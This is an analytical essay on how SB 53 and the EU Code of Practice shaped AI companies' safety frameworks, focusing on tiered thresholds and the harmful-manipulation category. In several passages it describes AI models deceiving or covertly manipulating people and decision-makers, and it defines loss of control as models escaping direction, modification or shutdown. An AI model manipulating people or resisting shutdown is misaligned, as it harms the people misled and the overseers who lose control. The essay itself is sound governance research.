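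Most of this resembles OpenAI's document, and the law explains the overlap well. Anthropic's voluntary policy at the time treated cyber operations as a capability to investigate and set no threshold for them, so SB 53 probably led Anthropic to include cyber offence in its compliance framework. The main difference between the two companies' lists of risks also fits this explanation. OpenAI wrote for both California and the EU and included harmful manipulation. Anthropic, which introduced its framework mainly in response to SB 53, did not name that risk, and it is not in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

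OpenAI may have borrowed from Anthropic the idea of keeping its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic explained in December that its voluntary policy would continue to reflect best practice even where this went beyond or differed from "current regulatory requirements". Five months later, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework would cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI almost certainly knew about Anthropic's document, but a company's lawyers would probably recommend separate documents even if they hadn't seen a rival's. The separation limits what the company can be fined for under its own framework, and lets staff revise the voluntary policy without going through a legal process each time.

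Despite this separation, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed in its voluntary policy to have safeguards it lacked could still break the law, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Since then the voluntary policies have diverged. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry in its voluntary policy, which it revised four more times by July. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework less than three months after publishing the Frontier Governance Framework. The laws may have made this easier by leading each company to meet its legal duties in a separate document. They can't be the original cause, since OpenAI cut its grades from four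 to two in April 2025, before the Code or SB 53 was final.

Other companies are harder to compare. Microsoft revised its existing framework in February 2026, and Google revised its own in April. Google linked to Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework in a footnote, so it knew how a rival had handled the law, but a company can revise a general-purpose framework for many reasons. Microsoft cited industry standards when it replaced its six-monthly tests with tests after a material change in risk. The Code also uses material change as a trigger for updating model reports, but it keeps the six-month interval that Microsoft dropped, so it explains Microsoft's change only partly at best.

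### Tiered thresholds, from company practice into law and back

Anthropic has described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. Williams and Freund also see the companies' frameworks as a source for the new laws. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it makes the company's early policy look more influential. The New York State Senate has less reason to credit the industry, but its bill contains a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. The Senate justified the law by adding that not all developers disclose enough.

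The requirement for tiered thresholds is an example of this process. In September 2023 Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and three months later OpenAI graded them from Low to Critical. Britain's October 2023 paper and the Seoul commitments made thresholds a government expectation, but neither required several tiers. By early 2025 most companies with a framework had thresholds based on capabilities.

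Measure 4.1 of the Code made the idea a specific obligation. For each of the four risks it names, a signatory must define tiers that:

- are based on model capabilities, though they may also take account of a model's tendencies or estimates of risk;
- are measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The first condition seems to have come from the companies. The drafters could have limited the probability of harm instead, as aviation regulators do, but they chose the approach AI companies had already taken. They had also been taking comments from the companies for months. The requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached goes beyond what most frameworks promised, so it looks more like the drafters' own contribution.

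SB 53 has a much weaker version, which requires a developer to describe its thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The word "may" suggests that legislators wanted existing frameworks to qualify without forcing everyone into the same design. They also had reason to be careful because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that by September 2025 the required "protocols" had become "frontier AI frameworks" and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after its latest amendment. It had also published its own proposal for a federal law earlier that year, so it was offering legislators a proposed text as well as the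 example of its own framework.

In their 2026 documents, Anthropic wrote of its "tiered system" and OpenAI numbered its tiers from 1 to 3. Both companies had used tiers since 2023, so the law did not cause them to adopt the practice. It probably did cause the name "risk tiers" in OpenAI's document, that document's new lowest tier, and the extension of tiers to loss of control.

OpenAI's Astra model may soon provide a better test of the Code's influence. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is in substance Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra has reached Tier 3, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires OpenAI to define a tier above it. A fourth tier would be good evidence that the Code had changed a framework, because neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's earlier practice requires a company to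 always have a tier that its models haven't reached.

Both texts also give companies a legal reason to study one another. California requires a developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The Code requires a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art", and defines best practice as whatever providers of such models accept as the best method at the time. If one signatory introduces a better test for deception, the Code gives the others a reason to copy it to keep their frameworks up to date.

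## Harmful manipulation as a risk category

Harmful manipulation is the risk that an AI model will help someone change what people believe or do, through deception or covert persuasion, with serious effects on a society or an important decision. Typical examples are election interference and coordinated influence campaigns. The category helps distinguish legal pressure from imitation because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to cover it, while California's SB 53 does not. Other companies could also have copied it from OpenAI, which began grading its models on persuasion in December 2023.

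### Whether manipulation is a severe harm

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that the category's risks did not fit its five criteria for inclusion. It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed, but severity is the most likely, because an influence campaign could swing a national election without causing the mass casualties or enormous economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

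Persuasion might also fail the tests that a harm be "net new" and that it be either instantaneous or irremediable. Propaganda and targeted advertising existed long before 2021, the year OpenAI uses as its baseline. Opinions also tend to shift gradually, which gives opponents time to respond.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from. None of these measures would hold back a model for being too persuasive. Under the 2023 framework, a high enough grade for persuasion could have blocked a release, so dropping persuasion as a category removed that limit.

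Some of the legislators who negotiated the EU's AI Act had made the opposing case a few weeks earlier, in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner responsible for technology. They were objecting to a draft of the Code of Practice, but their argument also applies to OpenAI's framework. They insisted that risks to fundamental rights and democracy are systemic risks, which the most influential AI companies must assess and mitigate. They warned that a company might facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation.

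Much of this disagreement is about which harms a framework should cover. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so a manipulated election can qualify even if it causes no deaths. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility contribute to a systemic risk but are not required for one.

Google includes harmful manipulation in its framework despite accepting much of the case against including it. Version 3.0 recommends only security level 2 for highly manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Similar considerations may have led OpenAI to drop the category.

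### How the category moved between companies and the Code

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Google DeepMind lists persuasion and manipulation among its priorities for new tests |
| December 2023 | OpenAI grades models on persuasion, from Low to Critical |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework without the category |
| November 2024 | The first draft of the EU Code lists "persuasion and manipulation" |
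| February 2025 | Version 2.0 of Google's framework still leaves it out |
| By late March 2025 | NVIDIA names persuasion in its first framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion |
| July 2025 | The final Code specifies "harmful manipulation" |
| September 2025 | Version 3.0 of Google's framework adds "harmful manipulation" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI includes "harmful manipulation" in its Frontier Governance Framework |

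The Code's list of risks shrank twice during drafting, but manipulation stayed on it each time. The European Commission's first draft listed six risks, with a broad entry on manipulation that included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five. It renamed the category "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and tied it to advanced capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion.

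The final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research had no separate entry after the first draft, and large-scale discrimination had none after the second. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so the definition covers a model that deceives one minister as well as one that floods social media.

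OpenAI may have helped to keep harmful manipulation in the Code. In the second draft, the drafters explained that one consideration in choosing risks was whether AI companies or scientists had already shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed. OpenAI was still grading models on persuasion at the time, which is an obvious example, though the drafters did not name it. OpenAI later dropped the category, then had to restore it because of the Code.

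The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomed the category's final wording as a starting point but found it too vague, particularly on electoral integrity and civic participation. That vagueness leaves companies considerable room to decide what to test for.

### OpenAI's return to the subject

OpenAI did not put manipulation back into its voluntary framework after signing the Code. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed harmful manipulation among Google DeepMind's risk domains but not among OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI brought the subject back only in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

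OpenAI defines harmful manipulation there as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which is the Code's phrase without the words "or beliefs". It mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It leaves out several things in the Code, including personalised targeting, high-stakes decision-makers and long conversations in which people may not notice that a model is influencing them.

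OpenAI gives manipulation much less attention than the other three risks:

| | Cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers in the public document | Three for each risk | None |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Yes | Not yet; approach in "early stages" |
| Main safeguard | Tests and safeguards before release, with monitoring afterwards | Preference for monitoring after release |

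OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", but that doesn't explain the lack of tiers, because it published three tiers for loss of control and describes most of them as exploratory too.

The Code seems to require more. Signatories may use another criterion where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four specified risks. They must also estimate the probability and severity of each of the four. OpenAI's document is a public summary of the framework it must give the EU's AI Office, so the full version may contain tiers for manipulation. But OpenAI says it currently estimates the other three risks, which suggests that it hasn't finished this work for manipulation.

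OpenAI has an argument for relying on monitoring, because an influence operation may use many accounts to spread messages that are individually harmless. A test of the model before release would not reveal the coordination, but monitoring might. However, monitoring can't prevent the first attempts, and it is less suited to the cases that OpenAI leaves out of its definition, such as a private conversation that misleads an official.

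The law best explains why OpenAI included the category. The company left its voluntary framework unchanged and covered manipulation only where it was responding to legal requirements, using the Code's name for the risk and part of its definition. If OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger, or had wanted to match Google, it would probably have restored the category to the Preparedness Framework, treated it in more depth and written at least one threshold.

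OpenAI could have taken its definition directly from a template, though this is less likely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code in including harmful manipulation among four key risks. But METR's definition omits the Code's reference to undermining democratic processes, which OpenAI includes.

The caveat that OpenAI attached to the category probably came from Google. In September 2025 Google called research on the subject "nascent" and its own assessment "exploratory", and said that its threshold and assessment were "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". Eight months later OpenAI called its approach exploratory because of the subject's "nascency", and repeated the last of Google's phrases word for word. The Code's definition contains nothing similar.

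OpenAI's version of the sentence also fits its document badly. Google's caveat refers to a threshold printed just below it. OpenAI wrote that "this risk tier" might change, but its public document shows no tier for manipulation. The phrase could be left over from OpenAI's full framework, but it would also make sense if someone had adapted Google's sentence. The two companies might instead have shared an unpublished draft. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence of direct borrowing between rivals' frameworks, and it concerns a category that OpenAI most likely included for legal reasons.

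### Anthropic, NVIDIA and the companies that did not sign

Anthropic also has both a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The same page lists harmful manipulation among the risks assessed under the Frontier Compliance Framework.

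When Anthropic announced its compliance framework for California in December 2025, it did not mention harmful manipulation, but it said the framework would also serve "other regulatory requirements". The page on voluntary commitments seems to be more recent, since the thresholds it describes fit the 2026 policy. Anthropic may have added manipulation to the compliance framework in the meantime, or it may have left the risk out of the announcement because the California law didn't require companies to cover it. Either possibility fits an explanation based on EU law.

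Manipulation also does not appear to have been a priority for Anthropic before then. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic singled out CBRN weapons among the catastrophic risks to assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework and Anthropic had never set a threshold for it, but both now cover manipulation in the document they use for legal compliance. Anthropic could have copied OpenAI or Google, but imitation alone would not explain why it kept manipulation out of its voluntary policy.

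NVIDIA is a counterexample, because it named persuasion in its framework several months before the final Code and was not on the list of signatories in August 2025. A company can therefore include the category without being legally required to. NVIDIA could have taken it from the first two drafts of the Code, which were already public, or from OpenAI, which had not yet dropped it. It could also have decided independently that persuasive models were dangerous. The word "persuasion" is too common for its use to be evidence of any one of these origins.

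The presence of harmful manipulation as a category in a framework is weak evidence of legal pressure. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, which, unlike NVIDIA, each have a voluntary document that leaves manipulation out and a compliance document that includes it.

Comparing signatories of the Code with other companies is much less informative, because *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* was still quoting the first frameworks of both groups in December 2025, including those of Cohere, which had signed, and Meta, which had refused. Some signatories may have covered manipulation only in documents they sent to the AI Office.

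### Why Google DeepMind added it

Google uses one framework for all purposes, so its addition is harder to explain. Version 3.0 sets a single threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory, but a model that reached it would need a safety case before external release. Google exempts only its exploratory misalignment thresholds from its criteria for acceptable risk.

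Google DeepMind gives its own research as the reason for the addition. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the addition "builds on and operationalizes" work on how generative AI manipulates people, and does not mention the Code. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for this capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

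Google DeepMind's later work makes this account credible. In March 2026, the company described a study that recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to three groups (Google DeepMind, 2026). One group received material without AI, and the other two interacted with a model under explicit or non-explicit steering. Researchers then measured participants' attitudes again and observed their behaviour. The company wanted to measure how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. An experiment like this can't predict the effect of a national campaign, but it weakens the argument that companies can only deal with manipulation after release.

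Research alone doesn't explain the date well. Google DeepMind had named manipulation as a priority for testing in October 2023, but left it out of two editions of its framework. In February 2025 the company may have lacked a good enough test, or it may have lacked a legal reason to include the category. The final Code supplied a legal reason that July.

The rest of version 3.0 makes it very likely that Google's writers had the Code in front of them:

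| Subject | Final Code | Google's version 3.0 or its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Early review of the framework | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy, or adherence to it, is "materially undermined" | The same two phrases, also applied to adequacy and adherence |
| Stages of assessment | Identification, analysis, acceptance determination | The same three stages in the same order |
| Repeating earlier work | Unnecessary for parts that are "still appropriate" | Unnecessary where a previous assessment is "still appropriate" |
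| Loss of control | Inability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Interference with the ability to "direct, modify or shut down" a model |
| Manipulation | Distorted "behaviour or beliefs"; "high-stakes decision-makers"; "multi-turn interactions" | Changed "beliefs and behavior"; "high stakes contexts"; change "over the course of interactions" |

In the section on updates in version 3.0, Google also wrote of managing "systemic risk", the EU's term, though it generally uses "severe risk" elsewhere. It changed this to "significant and severe risk" in version 3.1. The footnote on sources in version 3.0 does not mention the Code, which suggests that a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that a company did not draw on a document.

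OpenAI's old persuasion category is the least likely source of Google's. Google could have copied it from December 2023 onward, but added its own only after OpenAI had dropped its category. Google also used the Code's name, "harmful manipulation", instead of "persuasion", and set one threshold where OpenAI had four grades. OpenAI's example may have helped make manipulation a familiar subject for frameworks, but Google DeepMind was interested in it before OpenAI published the beta version of its framework.

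The influence of the Code's public drafts is harder to separate from that of the final version. Two drafts had listed manipulation by the time Google published version 2.0, so the drafts alone were evidently not enough to make Google add it. Google may still have started work on the new threshold that spring, expecting the category to survive, since it would have had good reason to prepare for a coming duty before the final text appeared.

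Most plausibly, the Code led Google to add the category in 2025, and the company's research enabled it to write a threshold. Google has since done little to develop the category in its framework. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security level to 2+, as it did for CBRN and cyber risks, but kept the threshold's wording and the label "exploratory". It added a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN but not for manipulation.

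The final Code came too late to have caused OpenAI's category of 2023 or NVIDIA's of early 2025. California's law is a poor explanation for Google's addition, since the governor approved it a week after version 3.0 appeared. The final Code, its drafts and Google's own research all came before September 2025, so the dates don't show how much each contributed to Google's decision. If the EU revised the Code to remove manipulation from the specified risks and Google kept its threshold, that would suggest that the company's own concern about manipulation was enough reason to keep it.
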